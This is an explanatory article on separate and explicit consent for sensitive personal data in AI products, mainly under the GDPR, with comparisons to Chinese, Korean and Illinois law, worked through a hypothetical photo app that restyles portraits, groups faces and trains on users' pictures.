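# Separate Consent for Sensitive Personal Data in AI Products

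## What does it mean to ask for consent separately?

Separate consent is agreement to one stated use of personal data, requested and given apart from agreement to anything else. With bundled consent, by contrast, a person taps "I agree" once to accept a product's general terms and authorise the company to use their data, often for several unrelated purposes. Several data-protection laws prohibit bundled consent for data about matters such as health, religion or sexual life, and for facial measurements that can identify someone. These rules often apply to companies that make AI products, because the photos, recordings and chats that people upload to get a result are also useful for recognising people and training the next model.

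### Personal data, controllers and legal bases

Much of the vocabulary comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The United Kingdom has its own version. Article 4 defines the terms, and it appears in *CHAPTER I*, part of the copy of the law published by Luxembourg's data-protection authority, the CNPD. Personal data are any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. A name, location data or physical features can identify someone, so a portrait usually counts as personal data even if nobody has labelled it. Processing means almost anything one can do with such data, including collecting, storing, altering and erasing it.

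These definitions are not quite settled. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition of personal data, and they take that position into talks with the European Parliament.

The controller is the company or body that decides why and how to process the data. For an app, this is normally the company that offers it. A hosting firm that only stores the pictures on that company's behalf is a processor. The duty to have a good reason for the processing falls mainly on the controller.

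That reason must be one that the law recognises, and lawyers call it a legal basis. Article 6, in the CNPD's *CHAPTER II*, lists six:

- the person has consented;
- the controller needs the data to perform a contract with the person, or to take steps the person requested before signing one;
- a legal obligation makes the processing necessary;
- somebody's vital interests depend on it;
- a task in the public interest requires it;
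- the controller or a third party has a legitimate interest that the person's own interests and rights do not override.

Consent is therefore one option among several. Luxembourg's data-protection authority, the CNPD, repeated this point in its *General reminder on consent as a condition of lawfulness in the GDPR* (2025) because controllers invoke consent so often. Sometimes consent is the wrong choice. When an online shop needs an address to deliver a parcel, the proper basis for using that address is the contract, according to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB)'s *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). The EDPB brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, and its guidance is the most detailed official account of what consent requires in Europe.

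Sensitive data is a general term for data that a law protects more strictly than the rest. The GDPR has a closed list, which it calls special categories: racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person uniquely, health, sex life and sexual orientation. Article 9 prohibits processing this data, with ten exceptions, the first of which is the person's explicit consent. Needing the data for a contract is not one of the exceptions, which is a large part of why consent matters much more for sensitive data than for a delivery address.

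The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Each of those adjectives is a legal test with its own case law and guidance. Explicit consent is stricter because the person has to state their agreement expressly.

### The contract, the notice and the consent request

Products tend to present three documents as one, although each has a different purpose. The quickest way to distinguish them is to look at what happens when the user declines each one.

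| Document | Its job | The user's part | If the user declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract (terms of service) | Fixes what the company and the user owe each other | Accepts it | There is no service |
| Notice (privacy policy) | Gives information about what the company does with data | Reads it, or doesn't | There is nothing to decline |
| Consent request | Puts a question: may the company use these data for this purpose? | Answers yes or no, and can take back a yes later | The company drops that use and, unless the service needs it, still supplies the service |

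The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 2/2019* (2019), which cover contract as a legal basis for online services, describe users who think they are giving consent when they accept terms of service, and companies that mistake a signed contract for consent. The Board calls contract and consent "entirely different concepts". The guidelines also rule out writing the extra use of data into the contract and then relying on the contract as the legal basis, because mentioning processing in a contract does not make it necessary for the service. Processing is necessary only if the company objectively needs it to deliver what the user asked for, not if it is merely useful to the business.

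The company must give the notice whether or not anyone agrees to anything. *The right to be informed (transparency) (Article 13 & 14 GDPR)*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists what the notice must contain, including the identity of the controller, the purposes and legal basis of the processing, the recipients, how long the company keeps the data, and the person's rights. When the company collects data directly from the person, it must provide all this at the time of collection.

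A consent request needs only some of the information in a privacy notice. It must include the facts a person needs for the decision, since nobody can agree to a use they have not heard of, but it can be short even if the notice is long. In an example from the European Data Protection Board, consent is still valid when a company's request covers the essentials but leaves the contact details of its data protection officer for a deeper layer of the notice.

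In February 2026, Turkey's data-protection board issued a decision on companies that mix privacy notices with consent texts, which it had found to be among the most common violations in the complaints it received. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *Türkiye's data protection board rules explicit consent texts and privacy notices*, companies may put the two texts on the same page, but under distinct headings and with a separate declaration for each. They can ask users to confirm that they have read the notice, but should not ask them to approve it, and should avoid wording such as "I have read, understood, accepted and give my explicit consent". The board also disapproves of companies collecting consent as a precaution when they already have another legal ground. That seems right in principle, and not only under Turkish law, because if the company would go ahead anyway, a user who answers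 "no" has been misled about the effect of refusing.

### A photo app with one button

Suppose a company offers a photo app that does three things. It restyles portraits, for example by turning an uploaded selfie into an oil painting. It groups the pictures on the user's phone by face. To do this, it computes a biometric template for each face, a set of numbers that software can compare with others to recognise a person. Finally, it keeps the uploaded pictures, which the company uses to improve its models.

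On first opening the app, the user sees one button, "I agree", and above it this clause:

> By tapping "I agree", you accept our Terms of Service and Privacy Policy and consent to our use of your photos, including the faces in them, to provide, personalise and improve our services. You can turn off "Improve our models" in Settings.

The screen has only one button, and users can't continue without tapping it. They get no switch for face grouping, and the switch for "Improve our models" is already on when the app is installed.

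The first sentence of the clause combines all three documents. With a single tap, the user accepts the contract, accepts a notice that doesn't require acceptance, and consents. The three verbs at the end presumably refer to the three functions, but the wording doesn't make this clear. "Provide" would mean the restyling that the user came for, "personalise" would mean computing face templates, and "improve" would mean keeping the pictures and training on them. European regulators have long held that a purpose such as "improving users' experience" is usually too vague to count as specific without further detail, and the European Data Protection Board quotes this position with approval.

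### Four faults that go by the name "bundled"

Critics who call a clause like this one bundled may mean any of four things. Strictly speaking, a company bundles consent when it hides the consent in a contract or uses one click to cover several purposes. People also use the word more loosely for consent that is required to use the service and consent that is set by default. The distinction matters because each fault needs a different fix, and a company can fix one without fixing the others.

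The European Data Protection Board says a company cannot obtain consent through the same action by which someone accepts its general terms, and an electronic request for consent cannot be a paragraph within those terms. A photo app therefore cannot treat the tap that lets a user in as consent to process faces. Such a tap is both unfair to the user and poor evidence of consent. Someone who taps "I agree" to restyle a selfie has shown that they want the selfie restyled, but not that they agree to the use of face templates, which they may never have noticed in the terms. The app has to ask for consent to face templates in a separate request.

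Users need a separate choice for each purpose. Some users of the photo app would be happy to have their pictures grouped by face but would hate to have them used for training, and the app gives them no way to accept only the first. The Board gives the example of a retailer that asks, in one request, for permission to send marketing emails and to share customers' details with other companies in its group. That consent is invalid because customers can't agree to one purpose without the other.

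Consent is separated by purpose, so one consent can cover several technical operations that serve the same purpose. The company behind the photo app would not need one permission to detect a face, another to compute the template and a third to store it, as long as all three steps are for grouping pictures. It would need new permission to use the templates for something else later. The Board gives the similar example of a cable television network that collects viewing habits to recommend films, and would need new consent to let outside firms use them to target advertising.

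Lawyers call it **conditionality** when a company makes consent a condition of using its service. For example, a user who refuses face grouping cannot use the photo app at all, even though restyling a portrait does not depend on sorting the rest of the library. The Board's first example of consent that is not free is also a photo-editing app. It will not run unless users turn on GPS location and accept behavioural advertising, though editing a photo requires neither.

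Whether a company can fairly refuse service to someone who withholds consent depends on what the service needs. Restyling a portrait requires processing it, so it is fair to refuse a painting to someone who withholds the picture. The need for face grouping is more debatable. The company could argue that it sells a photo organiser as well as a portrait tool, and that grouping by face is part of what people sign up for. That is a fair answer for users who want the organiser, but a weak one for users who only want the painting. The company could settle the matter by letting people use either function without the other.

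The "Improve our models" switch is on by default, so someone who never opens Settings has done nothing to indicate agreement. Under the GDPR, the European Data Protection Board treats pre-ticked boxes, silence, inactivity and continued use of a service as invalid consent. It applies the same rule to any arrangement that requires people to opt out. Having the switch off by default would fix this problem.

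The company could fix any one of these four faults and leave the others in place. Suppose it moves the consent out of the terms and onto its own screen, with a single button for all three purposes. The request is no longer hidden, but the user still cannot choose among the purposes. If the company then splits the screen into three compulsory requests, refusing any one still locks the user out. It could next make face grouping and model improvement optional but leave both switches on by default. Starting the switches in the off position would fix the last of the four faults, but the wording could still be too vague for anyone to know what they are agreeing to.

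### How far laws differ

Some statutes explicitly require "separate consent" (单独同意 in Chinese law). The best known is China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), which China Daily published in English as *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). In *Personal Information Protection Law (Draft)* (2020), Stanford University's DigiChina first translated the term as "specific consent" and then, after consultations, changed it to "separate consent" throughout. The correction matters to readers who know European law, where "specific" is already one of the general tests for consent.

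South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA) reaches a similar result by regulating the form of the request. Prighter's *Methods of Obtaining Consent* reproduces the text of Article 22, under which a controller must present each matter requiring consent distinctly and obtain consent for each category of matter separately.

The GDPR has no standalone rule called "separate consent". It reaches much the same result through its general tests for consent, supported by a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law). Under that recital, consent is presumed not to be free if people cannot consent separately to different processing operations when separate consent would be appropriate. This leaves room to argue about when it is appropriate, whereas a statute that requires separate consent can settle that question for the situations it covers.

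American law mostly follows a different model, which *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) describes as "notice and choice". A company publishes its practices, and people who dislike them can opt out or stop using the service. The great majority of US courts regard privacy notices as valid contracts, and they often treat continued use of a website or app as implicit consent to its terms. Courts can therefore accept a single document in place of the three in the table above, although some state privacy laws require express consent in particular circumstances.

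Laws with strict consent rules also allow much processing without consent. The GDPR provides five other legal bases for processing ordinary data, and Article 9 has nine exceptions for special category data that do not require explicit consent, including medical care under professional secrecy, legal claims, and data that people have manifestly made public themselves. A missing consent screen therefore does not prove a violation, and a defective one does not make all the processing it covers unlawful. If a regulator invalidated the photo app's clause, the company could probably keep restyling ordinary portraits because it needs them to perform the contract, but it would find the face templates much harder to justify.

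## When does a photo, a voice or a chat become sensitive data?

European law usually treats a portrait as ordinary personal data. Once software has measured the face in it to recognise the person elsewhere, the measurements are sensitive data, so the photo app's face templates are harder to justify than the portraits they come from. Chats raise another problem, since people type health and sexual details into them whether or not the company wants them.

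### How software turns a face into a template

The software first detects faces, which gives only the position of each face in the picture, usually as a rectangle. A phone camera does the same when it focuses on people. In the next step, alignment, the software finds landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose, then rotates, scales and crops the picture so that these points always fall in roughly the same place.

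A neural network then converts the aligned picture into a vector, a fixed-length list of often several hundred numbers. Developers train the network on many photos of each person, so that it produces similar vectors for pictures of the same person and different vectors for pictures of different people. Nobody could recognise a face by reading the list. *Biometric recognition*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls the original picture a sample and the numbers features. When a company stores the features for later comparison, they become a template.

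A common way to compare two vectors is to multiply their corresponding numbers and add the results. If every vector has length 1, the total is close to 1 for similar faces and much lower for dissimilar ones. In a toy example with only two numbers per vector, the template is (0.6, 0.8). A new selfie that gives (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and a stranger's selfie that gives (0.8, −0.6) scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the software accepts the first selfie and rejects the second.

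In practice, two samples never match exactly, even when they come from the same person, so the ICO describes the match score as a statistical estimate and warns companies not to treat it as fact. Lowering the threshold lets in more strangers but turns away fewer of the right people.

### Verification, identification and categorisation

A passport gate performs one-to-one verification, comparing the traveller's face with a single reference to check that they are who they claim to be. One-to-many identification compares a face with every reference in a database to find out who the person is, or whether they are in the database at all. False matches are more likely in a database search because each comparison adds another chance of error. If a system wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons, an impostor at the gate has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting through. At the same error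 rate, a stranger checked against 100,000 references has about a 63% chance of matching at least one, if the errors are independent.

The photo app's face grouping is closer to identification, although it has no list of names. It compares the faces in a library and groups the similar ones. The ICO considers the lack of names irrelevant, because a system can accurately single a person out without linking the face to a name.

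Categorisation puts a face into a class that many people share, such as an age band. Yoti, a British company that sells age checks, uses a network that reads each pixel as a number and estimates an age in 1 to 1.5 seconds, according to PPC Land's *Spain fines Yoti €950,000 over biometric data and consent failures*. The processing partly resembles face recognition, but the estimated age can't be used to tell one 30-year-old from another.

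### The GDPR's two tests for biometric data

EU data-protection law did not define biometric data before the reform that produced the GDPR (AI Now Institute, 2023). Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines them as personal data that result from specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that "allow or confirm" that person's unique identification. Under Article 9(1), biometric data are special category data only when a controller processes them "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person".

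Article 4(14) concerns what the data could be used to do, while Article 9(1) concerns the company's purpose in using them. The ICO draws this distinction in *Key data protection concepts*. A company can therefore hold biometric data that are not special category data if it does not try to recognise anyone.

An ordinary photo fails the Article 4(14) test because nobody has extracted anything from it. Under Recital 51, as quoted in PANELFIT's *Biometric data*, processing photographs should not "systematically" count as processing special category data, because photographs are biometric data only when someone processes them through a technical means that allows unique identification or authentication. A template for face grouping meets both tests. The ICO adds that data collected for recognition are special category data from the moment of collection, whether or not the software finds a match.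 Deleting the data quickly doesn't avoid this, because creating a vector is processing even if the vector exists for only a fraction of a second.

Voices follow the same pattern. In an ICO example, an employer records a meeting and can tell from the recording who is speaking. The recording is personal data but not biometric data. The employer then buys software that transcribes meetings and attributes each remark to a speaker, which requires enrolling everyone's voice as a template. Every stage of that process involves special category data. A tool that transcribes the words without telling voices apart would not turn the voices into special category data. One that labels speakers only as "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2" might, because a person can be singled out without being named.

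The purpose test leaves a gap that matters for generative AI. In *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026) describe a voice-cloning system that needs only a few seconds of audio to imitate a new speaker. It does this with a type of vector that engineers developed for verifying speakers. Such a vector can identify someone, so it is probably biometric data. But a company that uses the vector only to generate speech can argue that Article 9(1) does not apply to it, because the company isn't trying to identify anyone.

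### The dispute over age estimation

Yoti maintains that estimating an age from a face is not biometric processing. The ICO was less definite in its 2021 opinion on age checks, and Yoti complained that the opinion said age estimation "may" involve biometric data without explaining when. The question had come up while Yoti was in the ICO's sandbox, a programme in which companies develop products under the regulator's supervision. The ICO's *Yoti sandbox exit report* (2022) records that the two added it to their work plan. According to PPC Land, they agreed that age estimation falls outside the biometric rules when a company uses it only to categorise people.

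That is easy to accept for Article 9(1), because a company that only wants an age has no interest in who the person is. It is less obvious for Article 4(14), because the ICO reads the definition as covering any information produced along the way that could identify someone, however briefly it exists. The answer would then depend on how the developer built the model. A network trained only to predict age may discard most of what makes a face distinctive, whereas one built on a face-recognition network probably computes an identifying vector before it estimates age.

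Whether data count as biometric also depends on how precisely they must single a person out. *Legal nature biometric data*, an article on the EU reform, argues that biometric data require a higher threshold of identification than other personal data, which would leave more age estimators outside the definition. Recital 14 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 14 Biometric data*, seems to support a broader reading, because it lists categorisation as a use of biometric data alongside authentication and identification. But the recital also ties the term to the GDPR's definition, so it can't settle what that definition means.

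### The dispute over verification

Some companies say that they only authenticate users and that this is not "uniquely identifying" them. The wording gives them some support, because Recital 51 mentions both identification and authentication, while Article 9(1) mentions only identification. A lawyer could argue that the legislature left authentication out of the Article on purpose.

Regulators reject the companies' argument that verifying a user does not involve special category data. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2022 on the use of facial recognition technology* (2022), written for law enforcement, describe authentication and identification as distinct functions that both involve such data (paragraph 12, consultation version). The ICO takes the same view of verification, and Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, rejected the companies' argument when it fined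 Yoti in 2026 over the templates in its identity app. The regulators seem to be right, because verification confirms that a face belongs to the person who opened the account and to nobody else, and Article 4(14) expressly includes data that "confirm" unique identification.

The Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body, objects to the consequences. It argues in Biometric Update's *AVPA warns that Spanish regulator’s biometrics decision could tank EU Wallet scheme* that an identity app needs a biometric check to be secure, since otherwise a younger sibling could use it. That may justify adding an exception to Article 9, but it is a weak reason to think the article doesn't cover verification.

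It is less clear whether the Spanish decision also affects age estimation. Biometric Update's *Spain’s AEPD fines Yoti $1.1M for biometric data handling violations* limits the decision to the stored account templates. datenschutz notizen, a German data-protection blog, concludes that a service comes under Article 9 if any part of it relies on such templates, even if another part only estimates age. On either reading, the status of a tool that estimates age and keeps no template remains unsettled.

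### Sensitive by inference

Biometric data are unusual because whether they count as sensitive depends on why they are used. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), has held that data can fall into the other special categories, such as health and sexual orientation, because of what someone could work out from them.

The leading case is the CJEU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), which lawyers usually call OT. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. The state's ethics commission had to publish most of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but combined with the declarant's name it can reveal sexual orientation.

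The Court treated the names as sensitive, holding that publishing data that could indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation counts as processing special category data. Article 9 prohibits processing data "revealing" ethnic origin or political opinions, and data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. "Concerning" seems to require a more direct link, but the Court rejected that narrower reading because the GDPR defines data concerning health as data that reveal something about a person's health, and because the narrower reading would defeat the purpose of giving these categories extra protection.

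In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the CJEU applied this reasoning to ordinary shopping. A German pharmacist used Amazon to sell medicines that only pharmacies may sell but that need no prescription. Customers entered their names, delivery addresses and the details needed to fill the order. A rival pharmacist sued, arguing that customers had no chance to consent to the processing of their health data. The Court also held that EU law allows competitors to bring such suits, even if no regulator or customer has acted.

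The Court decided that these order details were data concerning health. An order links a medicine and its uses to an identifiable person, and it is enough that someone could deduce something about that person's health from it. This holds even if the customer might be buying for somebody else, because a certain degree of probability that the medicine is for the customer suffices, and the other person may also be identifiable, for example from a delivery address. It also doesn't matter whether the conclusion is correct or whether the seller wanted to draw it.

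Neither case involved a chatbot, but the reasoning readily applies to one. A user with a named account who asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with their antidepressant reveals more than the pharmacy order did, because the user has said whose medicine it is. A question about sex after a divorce may reveal something about two people's sex lives. The rules apply even if the chatbot's developer never asked for such details or the user was mistaken about the diagnosis. If the developer relies on consent, that consent must be explicit. In *Lindenapotheke*, the Court described this as consent to processing whose characteristics and purposes the company has presented accurately, comprehensively and in an easily understandable way. The Court also mentioned processing necessary for healthcare under a contract with a health professional, but a general-purpose chatbot is not a health professional.

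A developer could reply that every order for a medicine ties a person to a treatment, whereas most chats are about recipes, code or homework. The developer could add that if any text that permits a deduction were sensitive, a request for gluten-free recipes would be health data, and the special categories would cover much of ordinary life. The CJEU did not say in either judgment which deductions are too remote to count. The objection is fair for the gluten-free recipes, but not for a user who names their antidepressant. Because both kinds of chat arrive through the same text box, the developer has to plan for the sensitive ones before it knows which they are.

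Filtering out sensitive data solves only part of the problem. After the OT ruling, the law firm Van Bael & Bellis warned in *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* that removing sensitive categories from a database may not be enough, because other data can serve as proxies for them. It added that inferences from these proxies are especially hard to eliminate when machine learning is used. A filter also has to process a health detail to find it.

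The same reasoning creates difficulties for photos. A portrait may show a wheelchair or a religious head covering, from which anyone can infer something about health or belief. Under Recital 51, a photo is not automatically biometric data, but the recital doesn't rule out that the photo is sensitive on other grounds. Read literally, *Lindenapotheke* could bring many family albums within Article 9. The ICO avoids this result in the United Kingdom. Under its biometrics guidance, whether inferences about ethnic origin or health count as sensitive data depends on whether the company intends to draw them, a factor the CJEU called irrelevant.

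### Illinois and China

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) has a much shorter list and no provision on inference. It protects "biometric identifiers", which are retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints and any "scan of hand or face geometry", and it expressly excludes photographs. Unlike Article 9(1), the definition has no condition about why a company scanned a face, although a company can argue that a biometric identifier must at least be capable of identifying someone. Face grouping is an obvious candidate for coverage, and Illinois users have sued Apple over that feature in its Photos app. A health question typed into a chatbot is outside the definition.

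In China, personal information is sensitive if its leak or misuse would be likely to injure a person's dignity or endanger their safety or property. A national standard, GB/T 45574-2025, has spelled this out since November 2025. Morgan Lewis' *China’s New Standard on Sensitive Personal Information Goes Into Effect November 1* (2025) lists the standard's categories, which include biometrics, religious beliefs, medical and health information, financial accounts, location tracking and all personal information of children under 14.

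The standard is narrower than its 2020 predecessor. It drops identity card numbers, marital status and purchase records from the list, and excludes height, weight, blood type and blood pressure unless they relate to an illness or treatment. So someone who tells a fitness chatbot their weight has not necessarily disclosed sensitive information in China, but in the EU a lawyer could argue that height and weight together reveal something about health.

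According to DLA Piper, another law firm, the harm test overrides the list, so a listed item may turn out not to be sensitive, and harmless items may become sensitive when a company combines them. A purchase record that shows an HIV drug would surely qualify as sensitive, even though purchase records in general are not on the list. The standard is only a recommendation, and Morgan Lewis expects local branches of China's internet regulator to apply it differently from one another. The Chinese approach is therefore more sensible about trivial facts than the European one, but harder for a company to apply with confidence.

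### The photo app under each definition

| Function | GDPR | Illinois (BIPA) | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restyling a portrait | Ordinary personal data, unless the picture reveals health, religion or the like | The photo is excluded; a scan of the face made along the way may count | Probably not sensitive if the app extracts no biometric features; sensitive if the child is under 14 |
| Grouping pictures by face | Special category data, because the template serves to single people out | Very likely a scan of face geometry | Sensitive, as biometric information |
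| Keeping pictures to improve models | Not biometric data as plain photos, but some will reveal sensitive facts | Photos are excluded; scanning the faces during training may count | Depends on the harm a leak could cause, including from the pictures in combination |

The entries for restyling apply to an app that only repaints the picture. Some image generators preserve a likeness by feeding a face-recognition vector into the model, much as the voice-cloning system does with a speaker's voice. Such an app would compute biometric data for every portrait, including portraits of users who had turned off face grouping. Its developer could still argue that the vector falls outside the GDPR's special categories under the purpose test, but BIPA has no purpose test for a scan of face geometry.

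## Why does accepting terms of service not count as consent under the GDPR?

Accepting terms of service shows that a person wants the contract, but not that they agree to further uses of their data. A contract also can't justify processing special category data such as face templates. The photo app's company needs explicit consent to process those, and the clause above its "I agree" button fails almost every test the GDPR sets for consent.

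### How far a contract reaches

A company that processes special category data needs an exception under Article 9 as well as a legal basis under Article 6, and a contract can supply only the legal basis. The European Data Protection Board gives the example of a company that makes custom ski goggles for short-sighted customers. The company needs the customer's prescription to fulfil the contract, but it still has to ask for explicit consent because a prescription is health data. The photo app's company likewise has to ask for explicit consent to use face templates, though it can refuse to group faces for someone who declines, since grouping is impossible without templates.

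Even for ordinary data, companies can justify less on the basis of a contract than they tend to assume. The leading case is the CJEU's *Meta Platforms Inc. v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). People who clicked "Sign up" on Facebook accepted the terms of its owner, Meta. Under those terms, Meta collected data about their activity on other websites and apps, including its own services such as Instagram, and linked it to their Facebook accounts. In 2019, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Meta from making this a condition of using Facebook. Meta challenged the decision in a German court, which referred questions to the CJEU.

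The CJEU interprets necessity as strictly as the European Data Protection Board does. A contract justifies processing only if the company could not deliver the main thing the contract is for without it. If a contract covers several services that a company could provide independently, a court has to assess each one separately. The Court doubted that personalised content is necessary for a social network, because Meta could offer an equivalent network without it. By the same reasoning, a contract to restyle portraits doesn't justify face grouping for someone who only wants a painting, or training on their pictures.

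Under the judgment, Article 9 also applies to ordinary data that a company collects together with sensitive data and can't separate from it at the time of collection. One sensitive item is enough to prohibit processing the whole set, unless an exception applies. For a chatbot, one question about an antidepressant could bring a whole batch of chats about recipes and homework under Article 9.

The company also cannot easily rely on the exception for data that people have manifestly made public. The CJEU limited it to people who have explicitly chosen beforehand to make the data accessible to an unlimited number of others. A user who uploads a selfie to a private photo library has not made that choice.

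### Freely given

Users must be free to refuse consent. The European Data Protection Board presumes that consent is not free if it is a non-negotiable part of the terms. In the Meta case, the CJEU held that users must be able to refuse individual data processing operations that the contract doesn't require, without giving up the service altogether. It added that the company may offer these users an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". This wording has led to a separate dispute over paid alternatives.

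The judgment also helps clarify the GDPR's recital on separate consent, which applies only when separate consent is "appropriate". The CJEU considered it appropriate to let people consent separately to Meta's use of their data from inside Facebook and from elsewhere. It reasoned that Meta processed data on a very large scale, that the processing affected users significantly, and that users could not reasonably expect a social network to collect data about what they did elsewhere. If the German court found that users had no such choice, it would have to presume that their consent to the use of data from outside Facebook was not freely given.

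Separate consent seems at least as appropriate for the photo app as it was in the Meta case, even if the app's developer is much smaller than Facebook and processes far less data. Someone who uploads one selfie for an oil painting would hardly expect the app to measure every face in their library. Those measurements are also sensitive data, while only part of the outside data in the Meta case was. The app has one button and no way to refuse anything, so the clause fails this test.

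An imbalance of power also affects whether consent is valid. In Meta's case, the CJEU held that a company with a dominant market position can still obtain valid consent, but that its dominance is an important factor in deciding whether users consented freely. The European Data Protection Board is stricter about employers, accepting employees' consent only in exceptional circumstances, when refusing has no adverse consequences at all. An employer that wants to enrol every employee's voice in a transcription tool would therefore struggle to rely on consent, however well it designed the request.

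### Specific

In 2013, a German company called Planet49 ran an online lottery. Entrants gave their names and addresses on a form with two checkboxes. The first was empty, and entrants had to tick it to take part. Ticking it allowed sponsors and partners to send them advertising. A link led to a list of 57 companies, from which entrants could unsubscribe one at a time. If they didn't unsubscribe from enough of them, Planet49 would choose up to 30 for them. The second box, which was already ticked, allowed Planet49 to store cookies, small files that recorded what entrants did on advertisers' websites. A federation of German consumer organisations sued.

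The CJEU held in *Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband eV v Planet49 GmbH* (2019) that a pre-ticked box did not produce valid consent, because nobody can tell whether a person who leaves the tick in place has agreed or even noticed the box. The Court applied both the GDPR and the directive that the GDPR replaced, and found the GDPR's wording even stricter.

Planet49 also argued that entrants had consented to the cookies by pressing the button to take part. The CJEU rejected this too, because consent has to relate specifically to the processing in question, and a company can't infer it from a person's wishes about something else. This part of the judgment matters most for terms of service, since people press the photo app's "I agree" button to get into the app, just as entrants pressed Planet49's button to enter the lottery.

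The clause also combines three purposes. The European Data Protection Board expects a separate opt-in for each purpose and information about which data the company will use for it, and the clause provides neither.

The CJEU did not decide whether Planet49 could require people to consent to advertising before entering its lottery, because the German court had not asked that question. The judgment is therefore strong authority against inferring consent from another action, but it doesn't settle when a company may make consent a condition of a service.

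### Informed

Orange România, a mobile phone company, stored copies of its customers' identity documents with their contracts. Each contract stated that the customer had been informed of this and had consented. The same list of declarations covered direct marketing, market research and the storage of documents about the customer's health. Sales agents ticked the box for identity documents before the customer signed. The company accepted customers who refused consent, but the contract didn't mention this, and those customers had to sign an extra form. In March 2018, Romania's data-protection authority fined the company and ordered it to destroy the copies.

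The company went to court, and the case led to the CJEU's *Orange România SA v ANSPDCP* (2020). The Court held that consent is neither free nor informed if the contract misleads people about whether they can refuse the processing and still enter into the contract. The photo app's clause mentions that users can turn off "Improve our models", but it doesn't suggest that they can refuse face templates, and they can't.

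The European Data Protection Board lists the minimum a consent request must contain: the controller's identity, the purpose of each operation, the type of data, and the right to withdraw. Where relevant, the request must also mention automated decisions and the risks of sending data to countries without adequate protection. The list doesn't include how long the company will keep the data, but the CJEU, ruling six months after the Board adopted its guidelines, included the period of processing among the things people should know before they consent. A developer that relies only on the Board's list could therefore omit the period of processing, which a court would look for.

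The clause doesn't even cover everything on the Board's list. Users can't tell from "the faces in them" that software will measure each face and store the result, or from "improve" that the company will keep their pictures to train models.

### Unambiguous

The clause does better here because tapping a button is a deliberate act. According to the European Data Protection Board, scrolling through a page can never count as consent, but swiping a bar or turning a phone in a figure of eight can, provided that people know what the movement means. So the physical act matters less than whether it has one clear meaning. The "I agree" tap doesn't have one, because a user who wants face grouping and a user who never noticed the word "faces" both tap the same way.

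The "Improve our models" switch can't serve as evidence of consent to training either, because it is on by default, just as Planet49's second box was already ticked.

### Distinguishable and provable

When someone gives consent in a written declaration that also concerns other matters, Article 7(2) requires the company to present the request so that it is "clearly distinguishable from the other matters", in an accessible form and in plain language. Any part of the declaration that infringes the GDPR is not binding. The photo app's clause has some merits by this standard because it is short, appears on the first screen, and uses the word "consent". The European Data Protection Board wants companies to call a declaration of consent by its name. But the request shares a sentence and a button with the acceptance of the terms and the privacy policy, so a user can't easily tell the request apart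 from the contract.

The CJEU held that the company has to prove consent under Article 7(1). Orange România said its agents had explained the copying to customers and obtained their oral agreement before ticking the box, and the Court left it to the Romanian court to establish the facts. A signature under a contract with a ticked box doesn't prove consent by itself if nothing confirms that the customer read and understood the clause. And because customers have to consent actively, the company can't require an extra form from those who refuse, as Orange România did.

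The European Data Protection Board suggests that a company collecting consent online keep information about the session, a description of the steps the user went through, and a copy of what the screen showed. Pointing out that the website was correctly configured isn't enough. The photo app's company may well have flawless records of this kind. Better record-keeping still wouldn't help, because the records would show when a user tapped "I agree" but not which of the three uses the user agreed to.

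### As easy to withdraw as to give

Article 7(3) entitles people to withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it. The European Data Protection Board gives the example of a music festival that lets people consent to marketing online at any hour but accepts withdrawals only through a call centre on business days. This arrangement is not valid, even though the call is free. The photo app's switch for model improvement is better because users can find it in the app, but turning it off takes more effort than the single tap that supposedly turned it on. The app has no switch for face templates.

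The Board treats easy withdrawal as part of valid consent, so the missing switch undermines consent to the templates even for users who never want to withdraw it. Withdrawing consent must also not leave people worse off. In another Board example, a lifestyle app asks for access to the phone's motion sensor, which it doesn't need, and works only partly once the user revokes access. The Board concludes that the consent was never valid and that the company has to delete the movement data.

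When someone withdraws valid consent, earlier processing stays lawful, but the company must stop the processing and delete the data unless it has another legal basis for keeping them. Someone who turns off "Improve our models" could therefore expect the company to delete any pictures it had kept only for training.

### Explicit

Even if the clause passed every test so far, it would only give the company ordinary consent, and face templates require explicit consent under Article 9(2)(a). Explicit consent requires an express statement. According to the European Data Protection Board, people can make one without signing a paper document, for example by filling in an electronic form, sending an email, using an electronic signature or confirming orally on a recorded call. On a website, "Yes" and "No" boxes can be enough if the text itself expresses consent. "I, hereby, consent to the processing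 of my data" meets this condition, but "It is clear to me that my data will be processed" does not, because a person can know about the processing without agreeing to it.

The Board suggests, but doesn't require, a two-step method for consent involving a medical record. The person replies "I agree" to an email that sets out the data and the purpose, then confirms with a link or a code. On a phone, ordinary and explicit consent may differ little, since a "Yes" button under a clear question about face templates would probably satisfy both.

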